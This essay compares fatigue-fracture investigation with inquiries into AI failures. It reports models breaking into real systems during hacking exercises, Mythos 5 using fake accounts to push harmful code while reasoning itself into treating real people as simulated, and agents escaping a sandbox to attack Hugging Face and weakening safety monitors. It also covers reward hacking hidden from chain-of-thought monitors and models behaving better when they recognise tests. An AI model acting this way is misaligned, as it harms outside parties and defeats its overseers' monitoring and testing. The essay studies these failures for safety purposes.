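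The striation spacing is also the crack's growth per load cycle, which the Paris law predicts. If the striations are eight times as far apart as the designers' calculations imply, and the law's exponent m is 3, the stress range was about twice what they assumed.

Investigators used striations to study the crash of a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City, Iowa, which killed more than 110 people in July 1989. A titanium disc in the tail engine had burst. The number of striations roughly matched the disc's 15,503 take-offs and landings, so the crack had been growing for almost the disc's whole life. It had started at a flaw formed when the metal was made. Inspectors had examined the disc about 760 flights before the crash and missed the crack, which was already around half an inch long.

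The method has limits. When a crack grows more slowly than about 0.1 micrometres per load, it may need several loads to make one striation, so the count is too low. Close to the final break, the metal also tears between striations, so the count is too high. Aluminium alloys often show clear striations, but many strong steels show hardly any, and in some steels the metal's layered structure looks like striations. Small loads may leave no mark, so loads are harder to count on a wing than in a cabin. The two faces of a crack can also rub each other smooth, and seawater corrodes them. Even a perfect count leaves out the loads that it took to start the crack.

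### What an AI investigator has to keep

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what people need to preserve to investigate a failure by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser. They divide the causes into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an unclear request or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to observe, understand or decide correctly.

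To tell these apart, investigators need logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system, access to it, and information about its tools. Suppose a customer-service agent gives useless advice because the order database was receiving too many requests and rejected the agent's, so the agent never saw what the customer had bought. The conversation alone would suggest that the model is bad at its job, but the tool's records may show the rejected request, which retraining the model would not fix.

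Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases rarely contain such records, because companies report voluntarily and the records are sensitive. Sidhu and colleagues add that investigators also need to know about the organisation, including who approved a change and what risks the organisation had accepted. They warn that investigators may be unable to trace a decision through the memory systems of today's agents, especially when several agents work together. They also warn that logging what users type threatens users' privacy.

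Many models also write out their reasoning as they work, a kind of record that no axle provides. In one OpenAI evaluation that Ezell and colleagues mention, an agent's reasoning clearly showed its plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code.

An investigator who also has the exact weights can return to any point in the log, change one thing, and run the model forward many times. Repeated runs matter because chance affects what a model writes, so the original run is only one sample. Anthropic found this in September 2026, when it assessed four other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. One unreleased model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so it may have stopped by luck. An investigator with only the log could have concluded that a safeguard had worked.

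Researchers can also read a model's internal activity, as the OpenAI team did when it found the "toxic persona" feature. In general tests of the model Mythos 5, Anthropic found signs that the model was "aware" that some reckless actions were transgressive while it was taking them. For the incidents assessed in September, similar readings only weakly suggested that the model's writing was sometimes more confident than its internal state. Such readings are a useful check on the written reasoning, but nobody can yet use them to reconstruct a failure the way a metallurgist uses striations.

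### An attack replayed with the facts changed

On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute had been giving models hacking exercises that involved finding a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. It had deliberately left the models connected to the internet and switched off some of their safeguards. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that seven models made 122 runs, ten of which included actions outside the permitted limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs by Mythos 5.

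In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into software maintained by someone outside the exercise, and used fake accounts to press for its acceptance. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found no real-world harm. In its reasoning, the model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This suggested that the model had simply mistaken a real person for a simulated one. If so, clearer information should have stopped it.

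Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in the institute's full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The original run was too long for the model to process all at once, so the testing software periodically replaced the model's history with a summary. The researchers made such a summary just before the point where the model submitted the harmful code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. The model then resumed its task for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated responses from the computers it was trying to reach, so nothing it did could affect anyone. Separately, the researchers gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the rules allowed it.

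After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. The simple explanation is therefore at best incomplete, because the model kept attacking when its answers showed that it could draw the right conclusion.

When the researchers also added an outright ban to the summary, in a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, the model went on in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. In one of those three runs, the model's reasoning focused on contradictions within the edited summary, so the editing may have contributed. A ban would normally appear in the instructions, where it might have more effect, rather than in a summary.

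The researchers then examined the model's justifications. For instance, the maintainer's software included a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from it that the maintainer was an AI agent. But a human programmer who uses an AI assistant would have the same file, so the file isn't evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable models from Anthropic made fewer such errors, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

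The one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer really was human, so a model arguing for that conclusion had good evidence and less need of bad arguments. The gap between the model's answers and its conduct is stronger evidence, although it depends partly on what the model is asked. Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked after stating that this would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three of them.

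The replay also had an unavoidable flaw. A model that wrote "this is a simulation" was wrong in July but right in the replay. The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for its results to be very informative. They believe the problem did not seriously affect their findings about Mythos 5.

Nobody has explained why Mythos 5 behaves this way. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its training favoured finishing tasks, but they lacked information about that training. Anthropic, which has that information, searched it for the source of similar reasoning in the incidents it assessed in September and found no single root cause. If the training runs it examined had rewarded such reasoning directly, one would expect the reasoning to become more common during those runs, but it did not.

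Investigators also don't know why newer models do better. In 100 other simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Anthropic's later Opus 5 did so in 1 percent, and Opus 5.5 in none. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped. The institute can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered whether it was being tested in only 2 percent of its runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Investigators can reproduce this failure almost at will, which is stage two, but they can't tell whether the developer has fixed it.

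### How training can spoil the record

Much of this evidence came from what the models wrote, and developers can accidentally damage it. Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, but the penalty also mistakenly depends on the model's written reasoning. The model can then reduce the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts. Anyone reading only the reasoning would see fewer shortcuts and might think the model had improved, even if it took as many as before.

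The same weights produce a model's reasoning and its actions, so training that penalises certain words in the reasoning can remove those words without changing the actions. Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Ezell and colleagues, found that penalising models for reasoning about reward hacking could lead them to hide the hacking. To notice this, a developer needs a way to detect reward hacking that does not rely on the reasoning.

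A model's written reasoning can mislead even when nobody has penalised it. In July Anthropic said that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this claim and admitted that it should not have relied only on the models' stated beliefs. It also tested an automated monitor on the log of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor would have missed the attack, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. Asking the model afterwards was no more reliable, since Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

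### Striations and transcripts

A metallurgist can't break the same axle twice. A laboratory can crack new samples of the same alloy, but each sample is slightly different, and even the Comet airliners, built to one design, varied widely in how long they lasted. Copies of an AI model are identical, so if an investigator changes one sentence in the input and the model's behavior changes over many runs, the edit almost certainly caused it. The institute needed only a few such edits to reject an explanation that had seemed reasonable in July.

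On the other hand, a metallurgist can reproduce a railway failure in a laboratory that looks nothing like a railway, but an AI investigator has to make the test look like real use. This is getting harder as models get better at recognising tests.

People can misread a fracture surface, and rubbing or rust can ruin it, but unlike a model's reasoning, it cannot contain an argument for the wrong conclusion. The commands the model issued are closer to striations, because they show what it did, however it described its actions. An investigator should treat the command log as the physical evidence and the reasoning as a witness statement, which is always worth having and may be true.

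An engineer can also use the striations on one part to work out how fast a crack grew, then use that speed in a calculation for a different part. The 60 percent rate for Mythos 5 comes from one set of exercises, and doesn't show how other models would behave or how Mythos 5 would behave in an office.

Evidence of a failure can disappear, whether in metal or in an AI model. The navy spent months raising the Comet from the seabed off Elba, and a company can lose an AI record by deleting a log or retiring a model. Investigators also depend on whoever controls the evidence. The institute had the logs because it had run the exercise, but only Anthropic had the training records, and Anthropic was judging its own product. The two organisations shared their findings, and the institute is giving the transcripts to METR, an independent evaluation group, for a separate review.

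## What inquiries into deployed AI failures since 2016 have found

Few AI failures have had an investigation as thorough as the UK institute's inquiry into Mythos 5. To explain to policymakers how AI could go wrong, *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) relied on invented scenarios, such as software that blacks out a region by shutting down power stations. There are now enough public accounts of real failures to compare. Most of these failures involved both human-written code and behaviour a model had learned, and investigators usually explained the code much better than the learned behaviour.

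### Two self-driving cars

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. It was travelling at about 45 miles an hour, so it was still roughly 100 metres away from her, and a car braking hard from that speed can stop in about 30 metres.

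Uber's software first classified the woman as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post on an engineering mailing list, explains why this mattered. To work out how fast something is moving, a program needs at least two positions, x₁ and x₂, and the times at which it recorded them:

v = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

Each time the program changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking into the car's path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe. The system relied on the operator to take over, but she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

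This explanation applies well beyond the one accident, because any engineer who knew the rule could predict that the program would misjudge the path of an object whose classification kept changing. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

The investigators explained less about why the classification kept changing. They found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019), which helps explain why the software never settled on "pedestrian", but not why it switched between the other labels. Programmers wrote the rule that discarded the path, whereas a classifier of this kind learns from examples.

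In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. The woman's legs were in view of a side camera, but the software did not track them.

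Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software. It estimated that, without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Companies rarely publish such a figure after an AI failure. Cruise's cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a human driver, so the estimate implies between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions over that distance. One collision would be unlikely at the lower rate but unremarkable at the higher one, so it is weak evidence of whether the estimate was right. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before the cars had driven enough to test the estimate.

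### Faults in the servers

In August 2025 users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers raised this to 16 percent in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

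The last fault was in a compiler. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and a program then chooses among the most likely. Anthropic used an approximate method to find these quickly. The compiler sometimes translated this method incorrectly, so the program could miss the most likely word. The error appeared only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools.

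These faults are more like the Therac-25's race condition than like reward hacking. The model's weights were sound, and engineers could look for the faults in code and settings that people had written. Anthropic's usual tests had missed them partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company removed the compiler fault by replacing the approximate method with an exact one, which didn't require understanding how Claude writes.

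### Chatbots that picked up hate speech

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016, after testing it with a small group of users. In less than a day, Tay was praising Hitler. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a specific vulnerability. The Next Web (2016) pointed out that the company did not say what the vulnerability was.

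CNN Money (2016) reported that anyone could make Tay post a message by telling it to "repeat after me". This feature explains some of the tweets without any theory of machine learning, but it doesn't explain how people also tricked Tay into agreeing with hateful statements. A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online, and it misbehaved again.

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler. xAI explained on 12 July that an update had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. These included directions not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI said it had tested different parts of the instructions to find the lines responsible.

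That is better evidence than Microsoft gave about Tay, because xAI changed the suspected cause and watched what happened. But xAI also described the fault as independent of the underlying model, which is doubtful, because another model might have responded to the same lines by being merely rude. xAI's experiments could identify the lines that set off the behaviour, but not what in the model made it respond to an instruction to be blunt by praising Hitler.

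Grok had related failures before and after. In May 2025 it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. A few days after the July explanation, xAI found that a newer version searched the internet when asked for its surname and picked up a meme about the earlier posts.

### What training rewarded

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and encourage their doubtful ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believed the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

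An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a share w of the total score, the answers score

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one once w exceeds one-third. A developer who knew these numbers could calculate how much weight it was safe to give the ratings. OpenAI published no such numbers, nor any experiment in which it trained the model with and without the new signal. It also thought that other changes in the update might have contributed.

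Some of OpenAI's testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the other results looked good. Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* had already reported that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. OpenAI's tests therefore missed a known danger, as the Comet's tests had with fatigue in the cabin.

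Anthropic came closer to finding a cause in training after some of its models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, published a harmful software package that 15 real systems ran. In September 2026, Anthropic also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness.

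Anthropic also regretted a decision about how it trained Mythos 5. During development, it had trained one version with extra practice tasks designed to teach the model its limits. Some of these tasks were impossible to complete properly, and the model earned a reward on them only by accepting failure. The company released a version trained without the extra tasks, because employees found it more usable and its alignment test results were only slightly worse.

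After the incidents, researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it on a wider set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the new version averaged about 2.8 and the released one about 4.1. This supports the view that leaving out the tasks made Mythos 5's reasoning more biased, but it doesn't explain where the bias originally came from.

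Anthropic also tested its models in simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 in 31 percent. The UK institute found a far lower rate for Opus 5, but the two tests counted different actions, and Anthropic's test used a program that tried to provoke misbehaviour.

OpenAI had a larger incident in July 2026, when agents it was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack. None of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack, but a model deliberately trained to cheat did in 38 percent of runs. This makes reward hacking a plausible cause, though the simulation used a different model from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

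Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases from that year. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that the form was an invented police tip. These four categories are failure modes rather than mechanisms.

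### How far the explanations go

| Case | What happened | Mechanism named | Reproduced? | Predicts anything? | Recurred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Car killed a pedestrian | Program discarded her path when her label changed | Reconstructed from the car's data | Yes, which objects' paths it would misjudge | Not reported |
| Cruise, 2023 | Car dragged a pedestrian | Frontal collision mistaken for a side impact | Reconstructed from the car's data | A rough rate per mile | Not reported |
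| Claude servers, 2025 | Worse answers | Three faults in servers and a compiler | Yes, but inconsistently | Partly, which requests were at risk | Not reported |
| Tay, 2016 | Hateful tweets | "Repeat after me" feature, for some tweets | Yes, by users | Only for that feature | Yes, when relaunched |
| Grok, 2025 | Praise for Hitler | Old instructions back in use | Yes, by testing the instructions | Only for those lines | Related failures |
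| GPT-4o, 2025 | Flattery | User ratings weakened the main training signal | No experiment published | Direction only | Milder flattery persists |
| Claude hacking tests, 2026 | Break-ins at real organisations | Biased reasoning; missing practice tasks a likely contributor | Yes, in simulation | Only for similar tests | Less often in newer models |
| OpenAI agents, 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face | Reward hacking suspected | Simplified, with another model | No | Related incidents elsewhere |
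| Claude's unintended actions, 2026 | Workarounds on real websites | Cases grouped by action | Seen in tests and internal use | No | Too recent to say |

Cruise's estimate is the only number in the table that predicts how often a failure would occur in ordinary use, and nobody could check it. Uber's discarded path and the Claude server faults partly reach stage three, because engineers can work out from the code when these faults would cause a failure. For learned behaviour, the best inquiries reached stage two. Investigators could produce the failure and sometimes reduce it, but they had no measurement comparable to crack length that would let them calculate when it would occur.

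Correcting one fault may also do little to prevent the next. In one of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, a power company responds to a blackout by teaching its software to ignore obviously false data. A year later, the new version causes another blackout by running the turbines until they break.

### Who investigates, and what they can see

Of the cases in the table, only the Uber crash led to a full public report by a government accident investigator. The NTSB looked beyond the software and found that Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, removed a second operator from the car, and rarely checked whether operators followed the rules. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber could not supply records showing whether it had ever checked operators' phone use. The board concluded that Uber's self-driving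 division had an inadequate safety culture, which a company is unlikely to report about itself.

An inquiry can report a company's failings even when that company pays for it. Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported that Cruise's staff had shown regulators a video of the accident over a poor connection without telling them that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

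Outsiders also changed the account of the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices for METR, the evaluation group. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators wrote that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, when people had believed it was one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

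OpenAI published its own findings the same day. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that METR's work informed its analysis. But Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not disclosed everything.

Preparing for an outside review by METR helped Anthropic find a break-in it had missed. The company had already found three by searching about 141,000 test records. While gathering records for METR, its staff discovered some that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records and found no others as serious.

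In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that Anthropic had not said whether anyone noticed unexpected network traffic before the review, or whether anyone was responsible for checking the network logs. In its October report, Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a good reason, but the omissions prevent outsiders from repeating the analysis.

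METR's access has varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. In October, Anthropic gave METR researchers the same access to its systems as its own employees have. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported that this raised questions about the researchers' independence.

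METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. It wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Mythos 5 case supports this request, because nobody outside Anthropic could have compared the two ways of training the model.

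### Days instead of decades

The same record can be read much more hopefully. xAI identified the faulty instructions in four days, and OpenAI identified the feedback signal in a week. The Franklin Institute's findings on boilers came about twenty years after the explosion on the Washington, and the crystal theory of broken axles lasted sixty years. An AI company can also correct every copy of a model at once, whereas owners of lap-joint boilers kept using them for years after the Brockton explosion.

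The speed of correction is a real advantage, but a company can withdraw an update without knowing what was wrong with it. OpenAI could have withdrawn its GPT-4o update even if it had never suspected the ratings. The comparison with boilers also makes AI companies look slightly better than they should, because their engineers often look for kinds of fault they already know, as the Comet investigators did.

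Victorian engineers could also name a cause quickly, but after the Dee bridge collapsed, it was harder to find out which of the proposed causes was right. Anthropic published its first explanation of the break-ins a week after it began its review, and withdrew part of it six weeks later. The European Commission's reporting form for serious AI incidents allows for such corrections. According to Sidhu and colleagues, those filing it give the likely cause first and the definitive one in the final report.

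## Whether lessons about AI failure come in time and carry over

AI companies can often correct a failure within days, but earlier engineers needed years or decades to learn to predict a failure and write a rule against it. If AI developers need even a fraction of that time, they will apply each lesson to a model several generations newer than the one that failed.

### How long each lesson took

| Failure | First notable case | Time to a prediction | Time to a rule | Cases available to study |
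|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | 1816 | 21 years, in part | 36 years (US act of 1852); 99 years (ASME code) | 233 US steamboat explosions by 1848; over 2,000 boiler explosions in the 1880s |
| Railway axles | 1842 | 28 years (number of loads); 119 years (crack growth) | 28 years (German railway rules) | Hundreds of broken axles, perhaps thousands, by 1854 |
| Comet cabins | 1954 | 5 months (rough life, from the tank test); 7 years (crack growth) | 2½ years (British full-cabin test); 24 years (US damage tolerance) | Two crashes |
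| Reward hacking | 2016 | None after 10 years | Partial remedies | As many as researchers care to produce |

These times depend partly on where the count starts. Counting from Albert's broken mine chains would add several years to the time it took to explain the axle failures. The Comet's times are short because Hall's team inherited more than a century of research on fatigue. Still, the number of accidents clearly mattered less than what engineers already knew, since they argued for decades over hundreds of broken axles but needed only two Comet accidents to explain the failure.

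New AI models arrive every few months. The UK AI Security Institute published its inquiry into Mythos 5's July attack in October 2026, by which time Anthropic had two newer models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If a generation lasts four months, the two and a half years the British took to require full-cabin tests equals more than seven generations, and the 28 years for axles equals 84. But some new versions are just existing models with further training, so a lesson may well still apply after several of them.

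Reward hacking is probably the fairest comparison from AI. Researchers have known about it for ten years and can produce it whenever they like, but they still can't calculate when a particular model will cheat. For much of that time the known cases were in games and small experiments, so ten years overstates the effort that has gone into the problem. Even so, AI researchers seem to have enough failures to study, but they lack a measurement that would let them predict when a model will fail, as the stress intensity factor K let engineers predict when a crack would grow.

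### Research done by AI

AI agents might find such a measurement sooner than people would. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. In October they completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the agents may have improved by less than this.

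OpenAI's coding agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Watching a training run is a bit like inspecting a boiler, whereas finding a failure mechanism requires somebody to think of the right experiment. OpenAI's researchers still criticise the agents' research judgment, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports. The agents' judgment may soon improve. The researchers said OpenAI's Codex agent had helped to produce key ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

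People also have to check what the agents produce. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can at least use a program to check a formal proof line by line, but nobody has a similar program for checking an argument that a model is safe.

The agents may also cause the failures they are supposed to prevent, a problem railways did not face when inspecting axles. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

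Faster research also means faster change in the models that developers need to understand. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration, and that the 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check these figures very well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

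A little algebra shows why the two speeds have to be compared. Suppose a lesson takes L months of research at the old pace, and a new generation of models used to arrive every G months. If AI makes safety research s times faster and progress in capabilities c times faster, the number of generations that pass before developers learn the lesson is

(L / s) ÷ (G / c) = (L / G) × (c / s).

If L is 12 months and G is 4 months, three generations pass at the old pace. If capabilities speed up by a factor of 1.9 and safety research doesn't speed up, the number rises to 5.7. If both speed up equally, it stays at three. So AI helps developers catch up only if it speeds up safety research more than capabilities.

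Nobody has published good measurements of s. The closest is OpenAI's count of the weeks its researchers worked on safety and alignment. That count rose 77 percent between January and September, the largest absolute rise of any research area OpenAI tracked. OpenAI partly connects this rise to the Hugging Face attack, so a failure did prompt people to work on safety. But the count doesn't measure what they learned.

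There may be few generations of AI left in which to learn from failures. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were surprised by METR's estimate and now expect AI to be able to replace all human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

### Buying time

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, by at least six weeks, until January. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. A commenter there asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have used its computers for their post-training anyway.

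Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week postponement and found that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the postponement, so its researchers lose little time.

The six weeks could still be useful, since Amodei wanted them to improve one particular model before training it. But they are only about half the time between the Naples crash and the failure in Hall's tank, and Hall's team already knew how fatigue worked.

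Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a similar waiting period required by law, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Neither wait would delay it much because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a stricter limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They estimate that companies could gain about a year by limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of their computing power from January 2027. These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so one mistake could affect them all.

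People also disagree about how much time would be enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks many years are necessary and that the United States would need an agreement with China to get them. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Amodei to a driver who knows that the Grand Canyon is somewhere ahead in thick fog and slows down slightly instead of stopping. After the first Comet crash, British regulators took two and a half years to require full-cabin tests, longer than Amodei's year or two, although the tank test had pointed to cabin fatigue within six months.

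An accident can also force a delay. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. That month, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow the whole industry. They warned that competition discourages companies from slowing down alone.

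### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose developers do get enough time, and their model passes every safety test. If it fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians set this chance at 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n when n is large.

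After 3,000 tests without a failure, the developers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the model fails less than about once in 1,000 tries. Butler and Finelli's calculation for aircraft software follows the same rule, with hours in place of tests.

The rule holds only if the model and its conditions stay the same. When developers retrain the model or give it new tools, they have to start counting again, unless they understand it well enough to predict the effect of the change. An engineer who knows K can predict this for a crack under a heavier load.

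A model that recognises tests breaks the rule even if nobody changes anything. Suppose it recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other n(1 − r) tests provide evidence about real use, so the limit becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n(1 − r)).

If the model recognises nine tests in ten, 3,000 clean tests provide only as much evidence as 300 unrecognised ones, and the developers can rule out only failure rates above about one in 100. If it recognises every test, they can't rule out any failure rate. They also can't directly measure r, the share of tests the model recognises. They can count how often it writes that it is being tested, but it might recognise a test without mentioning it.

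Metal behaves the same whether or not anyone is studying it, so when Hall tested the Comet's cabin in the tank, he only had to worry about whether the water and the jacks reproduced the loads of a real flight.

### Failures that shrank and failures that stayed

In the UK institute's exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code in 60 percent of runs and the newer Opus 5.5 in none, but Opus 5.5 may have behaved well because it recognised the tests. No failures in 100 runs would put its true failure rate below about 3 percent. If it had recognised half of those runs as tests, only 50 would count and the limit would double to about 6 percent, still far below 60. The improvement could be an illusion only if Opus 5.5 had recognised nearly all of the runs as tests.

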